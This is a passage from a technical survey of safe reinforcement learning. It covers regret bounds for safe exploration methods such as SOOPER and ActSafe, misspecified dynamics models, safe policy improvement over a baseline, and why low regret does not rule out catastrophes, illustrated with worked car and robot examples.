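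Another assumption is that the prior policy is safe from the start of a trip and that its expected cost from every state is no higher than that of π⋆. A policy that drives slowly and brakes early may be safe from the start but fail the second requirement, for instance if it would skid when it took over in the middle of a fast corner. The check would then prevent the car from ever entering that corner at speed. Wendl and colleagues point out that SOOPER then converges to the best policy from which the prior policy can still take over safely. That policy may be worse than π⋆, however much data the car collects.

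### Information gain and the choice of kernel

The information gain is the largest possible value of

½ ln det(I + K/σ²)

over all choices of observation points, where K is the matrix of kernel values between them. Suppose the kernel equals 1 at distance zero and the noise variance σ² is 0.01. One observation gives an information gain of 2.3. A hundred observations at the same point give only 4.6, because most of them repeat what the learner already knows. A hundred observations at unrelated points would give 231. If there were always another unrelated point to visit, Γ would grow in proportion to the number of observations and the regret bound would be useless.

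How fast Γ grows depends on how smooth the dynamics are and on m, the total number of state components and actions. For the very smooth squared exponential kernel, *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) proved that Γ grows at most like (log N)^(m+1). Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, with a parameter ν that is roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated. For these kernels, *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) lowered the upper bound to N^(m/(2ν+m)), ignoring logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the known lower bound.

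SOOPER's regret bound is sublinear only if Γ^(7/2) grows more slowly than √N, which means that Γ must grow more slowly than N^(1/7). For a Matérn kernel this requires ν > 3m:

| System | Inputs m | Smoothness needed |
|---|---|---|
| One state component, one action | 2 | ν > 6 |
| Race car | 9 | ν > 27 |
| Race car with recent measurements added to the state | 45 | ν > 135 |

Engineers commonly choose ν = 1.5 or 2.5. With ν = 2.5 and only two inputs, the bound grows like N^1.5, which is worse than the trivial bound of maximum loss in every episode. The improvement to Γ^(5/2) would lower the requirement to ν > 2m, still far above the usual choices. This requirement for safely learning dynamics is much stricter than the one for finding the best point of an unknown function. For that problem, the best algorithms have regret of order √(NΓ), according to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for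 Bandit Optimization* (2025). That is sublinear for every Matérn kernel, though only barely if the function is rough and has many inputs.

With the squared exponential kernel, SOOPER's bound is sublinear for any number of inputs. But for three inputs the bound is (log N)^14 √N, which would fall below N only after about 10^60 episodes even if every constant were 1. For the race car's nine inputs, it would take about 10^184. Better estimates of Γ are unlikely to change the exponent of log N, since *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) derives tight rates for very smooth kernels. The hidden constants raise these episode counts further. Following them through the proof gives a factor of at least the tenth power of the effective horizon, or 10^20 if γ = 0.99.

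These growth rates also require a bounded set of inputs, as *Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (2023) notes, but a car's position may have no limit. Vignola and colleagues solve this problem by passing the state through a smooth function with a bounded range before applying the kernel.

The theorem shows that regret can become sublinear while the agent stays safe, but it does not predict how many episodes a real car needs.

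### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

SOOPER looks much better in the experiments than the constants in the theorems suggest, but the experiments use neural-network ensembles, to which the theorems do not directly apply.

The five simulated tasks with mismatched dynamics included walking robots, a robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, and a race car. In some, the researchers changed physical properties such as the length of a pole. For the race car, the prior policy came from a model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also hands over to a backup policy, and two standard CMDP algorithms without safety guarantees during learning. All methods started from the same prior policy. On each task, SOOPER's return matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. SOOPER always stayed within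 the budget on average over 128 trips, though individual trips may have exceeded it.

In another task, the agent had to swing up the pole using only camera images, given as three consecutive greyscale frames of 64 by 64 pixels. SOOPER learned its dynamics model on the output of a pretrained image encoder, and it stayed within the budget with a nearly optimal return. This matters because each image has thousands of pixels, far too many for a Gaussian process to model directly.

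Other tests examined what the prior policy contributes. In one, the researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. An agent that began with the prior policy trained on the larger goal stayed safe and learned quickly. An agent that began with the same policy but could only brake in an emergency also stayed safe but learned more slowly. Agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whichever backup they used. In another task, three prior policies with different degrees of caution led to the same final performance. SOOPER also stayed safe when the researchers disturbed its actions with uniform noise of up to an eighth of the full action range, although the theorems assume Gaussian noise added to the state.

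The real car was small and remote-controlled, received 60 commands per second, and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and in the motion-capture cameras made it hard to control. SOOPER roughly doubled the return of the prior policy, which came from a physics simulator. A second version, whose prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, also improved without exceeding the budget. The car could still hit things while staying within the budget, because the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy and was small for a light touch.

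### Exploring first, then earning

Before SOOPER, theoretical work on safe exploration usually separated expanding the set of policies known to be safe from earning reward. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, ignores the reward at first. In each episode, the agent considers only policies it can already show to be safe and chooses the one that would visit the states where its model is most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the safe policy with the highest guaranteed return.

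Their theorem guarantees safety in every episode and a simple regret of at most ε once the number of exploratory episodes exceeds a multiple of Γ³/ε². This requires Γ to grow more slowly than N^(1/3), so a Matérn kernel needs only ν > m. The race car would need ν > 9 instead of ν > 27. The factor multiplying Γ³/ε² includes the sixth power of the episode length, or 10^12 for episodes of 100 steps.

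The agent may perform badly while it explores, but exploration ends, and its total cost is limited. If the agent explores for n episodes, loses at most 1 in each and then loses √(Γ³/n) in every later episode, its cumulative regret is about

n + N√(Γ³/n)

With n = N^(2/3)Γ, this is 2N^(2/3)Γ. This bound grows faster than SOOPER's if Γ is logarithmic, but it is sublinear for many rougher kernels for which SOOPER's is not. The two bounds are not fully comparable, because ActSafe's regret is measured only against policies that it can reach through a series of small, safe changes while keeping a margin of ε.

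### Checking a finite number of models

Vignola and colleagues check each policy against a finite number of sample dynamics instead of the full set of plausible models. If one sample is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, it is enough to tighten the budget by

ζ√D · T²C/σ

where T is the episode length. With T = 100, D = 4, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, tightening the budget by 1 covers a distance of only 0.000005. The number of samples that the theorem requires, already enormous when B is large, grows further as ζ shrinks.

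Their method explores by requiring the total uncertainty along each planned trip to exceed a threshold, rather than by adding a bonus. If the policy with the highest predicted return meets the threshold, the agent uses that policy. Once no safe policy meets the threshold, the model is accurate enough along every safe trip, and exploration stops. The final policy is then within ε of the best one connected to the initial safe policies by a continuous path of safe policies. As in ActSafe, the number of episodes needed is proportional to Γ³/ε².

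In two simulated tasks with Gaussian-process models, 30 samples were enough to keep the agent safe in the main experiments, while an agent that checked only the average prediction violated the constraint in both. On the pendulum task, the method also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks on the same kind of race car used to test SOOPER. Over three runs of 75 episodes, the car improved on its prior policy and stayed within the budget, which again allowed light contact with the tyres. They describe the ensemble version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

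### Learning without resets

SOOPER, ActSafe and the sampling method all work in episodes, so someone has to return the car to a starting position after each one. They also limit only the expected cost. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead learns during a single continuous run, and with high probability its state never leaves the permitted region.

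The agent starts inside a known safe set of states. Every plan must stay within the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible model and all possible noise. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also reach a state where the dynamics are uncertain. The agent can replan on the way and continue without going back, as long as it remains able to return to the safe set.

The true dynamics can take the car somewhere other than planned. Prajapat and colleagues show that the agent learns something either way. Suppose there is no noise and the dynamics multiply an existing position error by at most 1.1 per step. If the model were accurate to 0.01 everywhere along the trip, the car could be at most 0.16 from its planned position after ten steps. If it is further away, it must have passed through at least one state where the model's error was more than 0.01, and the agent now has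 data from there. Otherwise, the car has come near the uncertain state it was aiming for.

After a finite number of such plans, no safe plan leads to a sufficiently uncertain state. At that point the agent can use practically every policy that is safe with some margin and that it can reach without passing through unsafe ones. A version that also maximises reward explores only as much as it needs to and reaches nearly optimal performance in finite time. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on car racing and on drone navigation with aerodynamic effects.

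Noise limits how small the margin can be. In the example, random disturbances of up to 0.05 per step could push the car almost 1 unit from its planned position in ten steps, even if the model were accurate to 0.01. The agent could learn nothing about the model from a smaller deviation, so it has to aim for states with much greater uncertainty to be sure of learning anything. The guarantee therefore allows an arbitrarily small margin only without noise, and otherwise the smallest margin is proportional to the largest disturbance.

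## Model error that more data cannot remove

A learner's model error can shrink to zero only if some model in the class it fits matches the true dynamics. If none does, the model class is misspecified, and the error stays above zero however much data the learner collects. The √T regret rates for linear systems, for example, assume that the real system is linear.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

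Suppose a car's deceleration is 6p² m/s², where p is the position of the brake pedal between 0 and 1, and an engineer fits a straight line to it. With measurements spread evenly over all pedal positions, the best line is 6p − 1. This line is too high by 0.5 m/s² at half pedal and too low by 1 m/s² at full pedal. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fitted model is about:

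| Measurements | Straight line | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 m/s² | 0.55 m/s² |
| 100 | 0.47 m/s² | 0.17 m/s² |
| 10,000 | 0.45 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² |

Error bars that take the straight line for granted keep narrowing around it, so the model does not stay calibrated.

### From a permanent error to linear regret

After t steps, a misspecified model has an estimation error of about 1/√t and a permanent misfit, m. If the loss at each step is the square of the error, as in linear quadratic control without constraints, regret after T steps is roughly

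ln T + m²T

The first term soon becomes negligible, and average regret approaches m² instead of zero. The constant terms in SPICE's regret bound have the same effect. When a constraint is binding, the controller also needs a permanent safety margin to cover m, which adds about m to the regret at each step. For m = 0.01, that is 100 times the regret per step without the constraint.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) shows how a regret bound changes when it allows for misspecification. The paper studies agents that learn a large library of policies before they have a task. The agent describes each task by d weights on a fixed set of features, such as a robot's speed and height. For each policy, it stores the successor features, the expected discounted totals of those features. The weights and successor features together give the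 policy's predicted return, so for a new task the agent only has to learn the weights from observed rewards.

If the features describe the reward exactly and the successor features are correct, regret over n episodes is at most of order d√n, ignoring logarithms. Rupf and colleagues then allow an error of ζ in the rewards and ξ in the successor features, and the bound becomes

d√n + ζdn + ξn√(dn)

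They describe this as "no longer sublinear". The last term grows like n^1.5, although an agent that can lose only a limited amount per episode cannot have regret that grows faster than n. With d = 1, ξ = 0.01 and constants of 1, the bound exceeds n after 10,000 episodes. It is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the agent's regret is linear. The errors are not directly in a dynamics model, though a change in the dynamics would make the successor features wrong.

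In tests on three simulated robots, the agent matched its comparison policy within five episodes, even though the assumptions of the sublinear bound did not hold. But the comparison policy came from the same library as the agent's policies, so if the library lacked a good policy for some task, the regret would not include the resulting loss.

### A head start from a simplified model

Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, prove a regret bound with separate terms for the model error that shrinks with more data and the error that remains. Their learner controls a linear system by modeling its matrices as a weighted sum of a few known basis matrices and estimating only the weights. The basis might come from earlier data on similar machines. The misspecification δ measures how far this basis is from one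 that could represent the true system.

The bound depends on whether ordinary noise is enough to reveal the weights:

| | Shrinking term | Permanent term |
|---|---|---|
| Learner must add exploration noise | √T log T | √δ · T |
| Ordinary noise is enough | log² T | δ² · T |

The shrinking term shrinks only as an average per step. For δ = 0.01 and constants of 1, the permanent loss is 0.1 per step in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Part of the larger loss comes from exploration, because the algorithm never reduces the variance of its added noise below a multiple of √δ.

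A misspecified model can still be the better choice for a long time. Suppose a learner that estimates everything from scratch has regret 10√T, and one with a simplified model has regret ln²T + 0.01T:

| Steps T | From scratch | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 185 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,191 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Lee and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of a cart balancing a pole. They fitted a basis to data from five similar carts, which left a misspecification of about 0.2. The learner using this basis initially had much lower regret than one that started from scratch, but the learner that started from scratch eventually overtook it. The simulations did not meet the theorem's strict conditions, but the trends were as predicted.

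The linear term may be avoidable. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the full matrices in the background and switching to those estimates once their error bars are narrower than the known limit on misspecification. This would work only if the real system is linear. In a follow-up, *Regret Analysis of Multi-task Representation Learning for Linear-Quadratic Adaptive Control* (2024), Lee, Toso and colleagues instead let many agents improve a shared basis while they learn.

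### When a wrong model still gives the right action

Some linear regret is unavoidable. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) studies algorithms that predict the payoff of each option with a linear formula. It shows that any algorithm with the optimal √T regret whenever the formula is right must have linear regret on some problem where the formula is wrong for a single option. The proof uses a problem with about √T options. To keep √T regret when the formula is right, an algorithm can try the options with low predicted payoffs only about √T times in total, so it tries some of them only a few times. If one of those is actually the best, the algorithm will probably miss it. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) extends a linear lower bound of this kind to MDPs.

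A model can predict every return wrongly and still rank the best policy first. If a motorway route earns 60 and a back road earns 41, an error of 5 in each prediction does not change the choice, and regret is zero. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) studies this more favourable case, in which each option's error is small compared with how far the option falls short of the best one. Misspecification is therefore most harmful when several options are almost equally good.

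### Why the best fit can give a bad plan

The line 6p − 1 has the lowest average error over all pedal positions, but a car that brakes gently might use only positions between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, the line overestimates braking by 0.44 to 0.5 m/s², so the car would start to brake too late. The line 6p − 1.48 is wrong by at most 0.04 m/s² in the same range. It is the better model for this car, even though its typical error over all positions is 0.66 m/s², compared with 0.45 m/s² for 6p − 1.

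A learner cannot simply fit its model to the right range in advance, because the range depends on the policy and the policy depends on the model. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem without assuming that the model class contains the true system. For a learner that collects one batch of data, fits a model and plans with it, they prove that the extra cost compared with any other policy π′ is at most

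planning error + ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] · γC/(1−γ)² · (modelling error + generalisation error)

Here π̂ is the learned policy and C is the range of costs per step. The factor c(π) is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy π visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Generalisation error comes from having a finite sample, and typically falls like 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Modelling error is the lowest average error that any model in the class could achieve on the data, so more data cannot remove it.

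The most troublesome factor is c(π̂), which is unknown before planning. If the data contain little hard braking, a model can badly underestimate its cost, and the planner will then favour hard braking. In that case c(π̂) is very large, and a small average error on the data guarantees almost nothing.

Ross and Bagnell address this by continuing to collect data with the policies that the planner produces. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), takes half of each new batch from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations. It then refits the model to all the data and plans again. This removes c(π̂) from the bound for the best policy it finds. The factor c(π′) remains, because no learner can be expected to match a policy that visits states that the data rarely cover.

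DAgger was tested on a simulated helicopter that had to hover, including a version with a delay that the model could not represent. It outperformed the single-batch method with all three exploration sources and eventually did better than the expert controller. The single-batch method worked well with only one of the three sources in each version.

Modelling error still causes a permanent loss, which scales with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. DAgger also has no safety guarantee, because it identifies bad policies by running them. The researchers stopped training runs in which the simulated helicopter drifted too far from its target.

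### Doing no worse than a known baseline

If the model will never be accurate enough to find the best policy, an engineer can aim for a policy at least as good as the one already in use, called the baseline. Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow (2016) develop this idea in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. "Safe" here means only that the new policy's return is no lower than the baseline's, so either policy may still violate a safety constraint.

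Their method needs an error function e(x, a), which limits the model's error separately for each state x and action a:

Σ|P(x′|x, a) − P̂(x′|x, a)| ≤ e(x, a)

The left-hand side is twice the total variation distance. The limit e can come from knowledge of the system, in which case it can include misspecification. It can also come from visit counts, using a bound like the one from Hoeffding's inequality but applied to all states and actions at once. With 100 states, 10 actions and 95% confidence, the limit from visit counts is 1.26 after 100 observations. Below about 40 observations it exceeds 2, the largest possible error, so it is uninformative.

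The method considers every dynamics P that the error function allows, and chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline π_B:

max over π of min over P of [J_P(π) − J_P(π_B)]

The baseline scores zero, so the best score cannot be negative. Since the true dynamics are among those considered, the chosen policy's true return is at least the baseline's.

Evaluating both policies under the same P can identify improvements that the usual test rejects. The usual test accepts a new policy only if its worst return beats the baseline's best return. Suppose a new route starts with a shortcut worth 1 and then joins the old route on a stretch whose value could be anywhere from −10 to 10. The new route's worst return is −9 and the old route's best is 10, so the usual test rejects the new route. But the new route is better by 1 whatever the shared stretch is worth, so a comparison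 under the same P accepts it. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) similarly finds that regret in linear control is more meaningful when the baseline faces the same uncertain system as the controller.

The best choice may be random. Suppose one change to the baseline gains 1 under some dynamics and 0 under others, while another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

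Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also bound the regret against the best policy π⋆. It is at most the smaller of two limits:

- 2γr_max/(1−γ)² times the sum of the average errors e along the trips of π⋆ and of the baseline
- the baseline's own regret

Errors in places that neither policy visits don't affect the bound. The corresponding bound for a planner that simply trusts the model uses the largest error anywhere. However, if the error is the same everywhere, the first limit is twice as large as the trusting planner's bound. The method is then attractive because of its second limit, which holds however bad the model is. With a permanent model error, regret against π⋆ can still grow linearly, but regret against the baseline never becomes positive.

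### The cost of comparing policies exactly

Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient algorithm for it. Even finding the worst dynamics for one given policy is NP-hard. An outcome that hurts the new policy may also hurt the baseline, so an algorithm cannot choose the worst outcome separately at each state, as it could in an ordinary worst-case calculation.

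The problem becomes tractable if the model is exact for every action the baseline takes. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and only the new policy's worst case has to be calculated. The researchers' practical algorithm therefore sets e to zero for the baseline's actions. This is reasonable if the baseline generated most of the data, but the proof of safety no longer applies if the model is wrong about those actions.

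This algorithm treats the baseline's actions as having no uncertainty and penalizes every other action for model error. It therefore keeps the baseline's action where the model is poor and changes it where the model is accurate enough to show an improvement. In a simulation of customers using a website, the algorithm found much better policies than other methods did when data were scarce, while optimizing as if the model were correct could give much worse results than keeping the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most tests of using a battery to trade electricity at uncertain prices.

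### Later work on safe policy improvement

A popular later method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), replaces the worst-case calculation with a count of how often each action appears in the data. It copies the baseline's probability for any action whose count is below a threshold, and optimises the rest. The theory requires so many observations that people usually choose the threshold by hand, according to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025). That paper reduces the required number of observations by using known relations between probabilities, for example that the same brake wear affects every speed. If one of these relations were wrong, the model would be misspecified again.

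SPIBB has no separate limit on the risk of an accident. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield computed from the same data. They put an interval around each transition probability, calculate the worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target, and remove actions for which that chance is too high. In most cases the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

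The intervals can be wide. With 1,000 possible transitions, 95% overall confidence and 100 observations of an action, each estimated probability can be off by up to 0.23. An action with an estimated 1% chance of an immediate crash then has a worst-case chance of 24%. The method also assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, so the intervals do not account for a crash through a transition the engineer left out.

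*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to agents that keep learning with neural networks. Its theorem guarantees the improvement that the model predicts, minus a term proportional to the model's average error on the current policy's data. The theorem applies only if no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely in one update. With γ = 0.99, an action with a probability of 0.001 would need more than 600 updates to reach 0.5, so the agent can collect data on that action before relying on it. The practical algorithm discourages changes above this limit but does not strictly prevent them. If some of the model's error is permanent, the theorem still cannot confirm predicted improvements smaller than the term that error produces.

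### Can prediction errors reveal a wrong model class?

An agent can detect this kind of model error if it has enough data in the right places. In the braking example, random measurement error alone would give an average squared error of 1, while the straight-line model gives 1.2. With 100 measurements, this average varies by chance by about 0.14, so the difference of 0.2 is easy to miss. With 1,000 measurements, the chance variation falls to about 0.045 and the difference is clear.

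This test requires the engineer to know the size of the random error, since otherwise they can't tell a bad model from a noisy brake. The pattern of errors is more informative. When the pedal is above 0.9, measurements are on average 0.7 m/s² above the line, and 100 such measurements are enough to show this. Fitting a quadratic curve instead of a line would remove the pattern.

DAgger can also test whether the model class is adequate. If planning works well but DAgger's policies still perform poorly compared with a policy that the exploration data cover, Ross and Bagnell's theorem implies that no model in the class has low error on the collected data. The engineer then needs a better model class rather than more data of the same kind.

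General-purpose tests can miss errors. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared several methods for detecting 15 simulator faults. Without noise, standard statistical tests found 10 to 12 of them, and each raised a false alarm on one of two fault-free simulators. A test of algebraic relations between the variables found all 15 with no false alarms.

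An alarm also doesn't always show what is wrong. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested monitors that check a robot's proposed motions. Prediction error alone separated normal from artificially disturbed motions very well, but combining several warning signals into one score hid whether a motion contradicted the model or was merely unlike the recorded data. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a robot controller that keeps uncertainty from learning separate from the probability that the model cannot fit the current conditions.

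Some robots can correct a persistent error without finding its cause. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses recent prediction errors to adjust the next predictions, which cancels a constant bias under stable conditions. The correction starts only after the robot has experienced the error.

### Places the agent has never been

Prediction errors contain no direct information about states the agent has never visited. If a car has only ever braked with its pedal halfway down, for example, its prediction errors don't directly measure how wrong the model is about full braking.

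A few visits to a region may not help much either. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the current policy almost never enters a region where the model predicts a reward of 20 but the true reward is negative. This mistake hardly affects the average training error, yet the best policy under the model goes straight to that region.

That mistake at least produces data, because the agent acts on the prediction and observes the result. The opposite mistake can last forever. If the model wrongly predicts that taking a corner fast is dangerous, a cautious car never tests the prediction. The model's prediction errors could then stay close to zero while the car loses the same amount of time on every trip.

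An agent that knows its model class is wrong still needs an upper limit on the error. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows that, without such a limit, a linear formula is effectively no more useful than no formula. For full braking, the limit could come from a manufacturer's test or a trial on an empty track. Without either, the method of Ghavamzadeh and colleagues would have to set e to its maximum for full braking and would normally keep the baseline's behavior.

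## What a regret bound proves about safety

A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses. It shows that the learner is also safe only if four more statements are true:

- The reward counts the harm.
- The comparison policy is itself safe.
- A low average rules out single disasters.
- The model error bound is true.

Even a learner with a perfect model can therefore have low regret and do serious harm.

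### When the reward leaves out the harm

A CMDP defines the safety cost separately from the reward, and regret measures only the reward. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out that regret can be negative, because a policy that violates the constraints may collect more reward than the best safe policy.

An engineer can put the harm into the reward by subtracting M for every crash. If the comparison policy never crashes, then

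number of crashes = (regret + extra reward from risky driving)/M

Suppose risky driving earns an extra 0.02 per trip and the crash penalty M is 1. After a million trips, a car with zero regret could have crashed 20,000 times. With M = 1,000, it could have crashed 20 times. For a regret bound to keep harm rare, the penalty has to be large compared with what the agent can gain by taking risks, and someone has to think of each kind of harm in advance.

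### What the comparison policy may do

Regret measures only the harm beyond what the comparison policy would cause. If that policy is a human driver with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at each step, a learner that drives exactly the same way has zero regret, even though it will almost certainly crash within a million steps.

The policy with the highest average return is sometimes the dangerous one. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where a bystander destroys the robot on average in one trip out of a hundred. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80.

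If the owner replaces a destroyed robot before the next trip, and the reward does not include the robot's price, the direct route is the best policy. A learner that takes the safe route has a regret of about 9 per trip. If the robot is irreplaceable, the direct route has an expected total of at most 8,910 points, however many trips the owner plans. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards.

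The meaning of a regret bound also depends on which states the comparison uses. Some definitions of regret measure how well the comparison policy would have done in the states that the learner actually reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this leaves out the later losses caused by a permanent mistake. Suppose a car could earn a reward of 1 at each of a million steps but wrecks itself at the first. No policy could earn anything from the wrecked state, so the car's regret stays at 1 or less. If the comparison policy instead gets a separate run from the same starting point, the car's regret is almost a million.

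### Ten thousand catastrophes at an average of 0.01

Suppose now that the reward does count the harm and that the comparison policy never causes any. Each catastrophe costs 1, the learner otherwise earns as much as the comparison policy, and a theorem limits its regret to 10√T after T steps:

| Steps T | Catastrophes the bound allows | Average regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
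| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The average falls towards zero while the number of catastrophes the bound allows keeps growing. The learner may cause far fewer, since 10√T is only an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

A larger penalty for catastrophes doesn't help, because regret bounds normally grow in proportion to the range of the rewards. If the penalty rises from 1 to 1,000, a bound of 10√T becomes 10,000√T, which still allows 10,000 catastrophes over a million steps.

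This count assumes that the learner can continue after a catastrophe, as a company with a fleet of cars can. If a catastrophe instead ends the run, and the comparison policy earns 1 at every step, regret is the expected number of steps lost. A regret bound of 10,000 does limit the risk of an early catastrophe in this case. A catastrophe in the first half of a million-step run loses at least 500,000 steps, so its probability can be at most 2%. But a car that is certain to crash 10,000 steps before the end also satisfies the bound.

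Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, conclude that the usual goal of sublinear regret implicitly assumes that catastrophes are impossible. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding one altogether. Their stricter goal, subconstant regret, requires the learner's total extra risk, compared with a human mentor's, to shrink towards zero as the planned length of the run increases. An algorithm can meet this goal only by being more careful from the start when it expects a longer run.

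### How violations cancel

Researchers also add up constraint violations over the course of learning, and the total depends on what they let cancel. Suppose the speed limit is 20 m/s and a car makes two short trips. The table shows how far its speed is above or below the limit:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Trip 2 | −3 | +1 | −2 |

The sum over both trips is zero, even though the car broke the limit. Counting only trips with a positive sum gives a violation of 2. Counting every step above the limit gives 4.

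Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for CMDPs with a finite number of states. Two of them choose each policy by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For these, the sum of the positive violations grows at most like √K over K episodes. The other two penalise the safety cost with a weight that rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. These algorithms need less computation and resemble many practical methods, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed sum of violations, in which a cautious episode offsets a dangerous one.

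This cancellation also happens in practice. When the penalty for speeding is high, the car drives slowly, so the penalty falls until the car speeds again. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that the average of all the policies converges to the best safe one, while the individual policies keep oscillating around it. A learner could be unsafe in every second episode and still have zero signed regret. The differences in reward would also cancel, because the unsafe episodes earn more than the best safe policy and the overcautious ones earn less.

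Müller and colleagues damp these swings by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and pulling the Lagrange multiplier back towards zero. They prove that the positive violations then add up to at most a multiple of K^0.93. They also show that if the positive violations add up to V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With a million episodes, ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, a √K bound allows 10,000 such episodes, or 1%. The K^0.93 bound allows 3.8 million, which is more than the total number of episodes, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

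Their simulations look much better than that. On a randomly generated problem with five states, the undamped algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the damped one settled on a safe policy. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the undamped algorithm's oscillations but not their size. The researchers tuned the damping by hand because, with the settings from their theorem, the benefit would have appeared only after many episodes.

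### Counting every step

Counting only positive violations by episode still lets a slow step offset a fast one within the same trip. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) count every step whose expected cost exceeds a threshold, and no step can offset another. Their algorithm achieves √K rates for both regret and violations. If every action above the threshold exceeds it by at least a fixed gap, violations grow only like a power of log K.

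The agent still has to find out which actions are unsafe by trying them. The algorithm doesn't require a known safe policy, and it allows each action until it has shown that action to be unsafe. A shield is stricter because it blocks any action it cannot show to be safe. Zuo and colleagues work out how many tries the agent needs. If an action's average cost is 0.1 above the threshold, the agent needs about 1/0.1², or 100, tries to identify it as unsafe. If an action looks harmless but leads, once in 1,000 tries, to a state where the only available action is 0.1 above the threshold, the agent needs about 100,000 tries and reaches that state about 100 times.

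The threshold also applies to the average cost of an action. If a crash costs 1 and the threshold is 0.01, an action with a 0.5% chance of a crash satisfies the constraint. An agent can therefore crash many times with a violation count of zero, even though the count doesn't let safe actions offset unsafe ones.

### Two roads that look the same

Trying dangerous actions a limited number of times is acceptable only if the agent survives them. Suppose a car with no prior knowledge comes to a fork where the two roads look identical. One leads to a motorway, where the car will receive a reward of 1 at every later step. The other ends at a collapsed bridge, where it will receive 0 at every later step.

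Let p be the probability that the car goes left. It must be the same whether the bridge is on the left or on the right, because the car has seen nothing that could tell the two cases apart. Over T steps, the expected regret is

- p(T − 1) if the bridge is on the left
- (1 − p)(T − 1) if the bridge is on the right

These add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the two worlds regret is (T − 1)/2 or more. For a million steps that is about 500,000. Tossing a coin or using a better planning method doesn't help, and neither does stopping at the fork, since a parked car also loses 1 at every step. So no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

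Most regret theorems assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In an episodic problem, the agent goes back to the start after each episode, so a fatal action loses at most one episode's reward. The results of Zuo and colleagues and of Wendl and colleagues are for episodic problems, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem for their approach. Other theorems assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technical condition, although most physical systems break before they explore much.

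Without such an assumption, the agent needs some information about the bridge before it chooses a road.

### Keeping a way home

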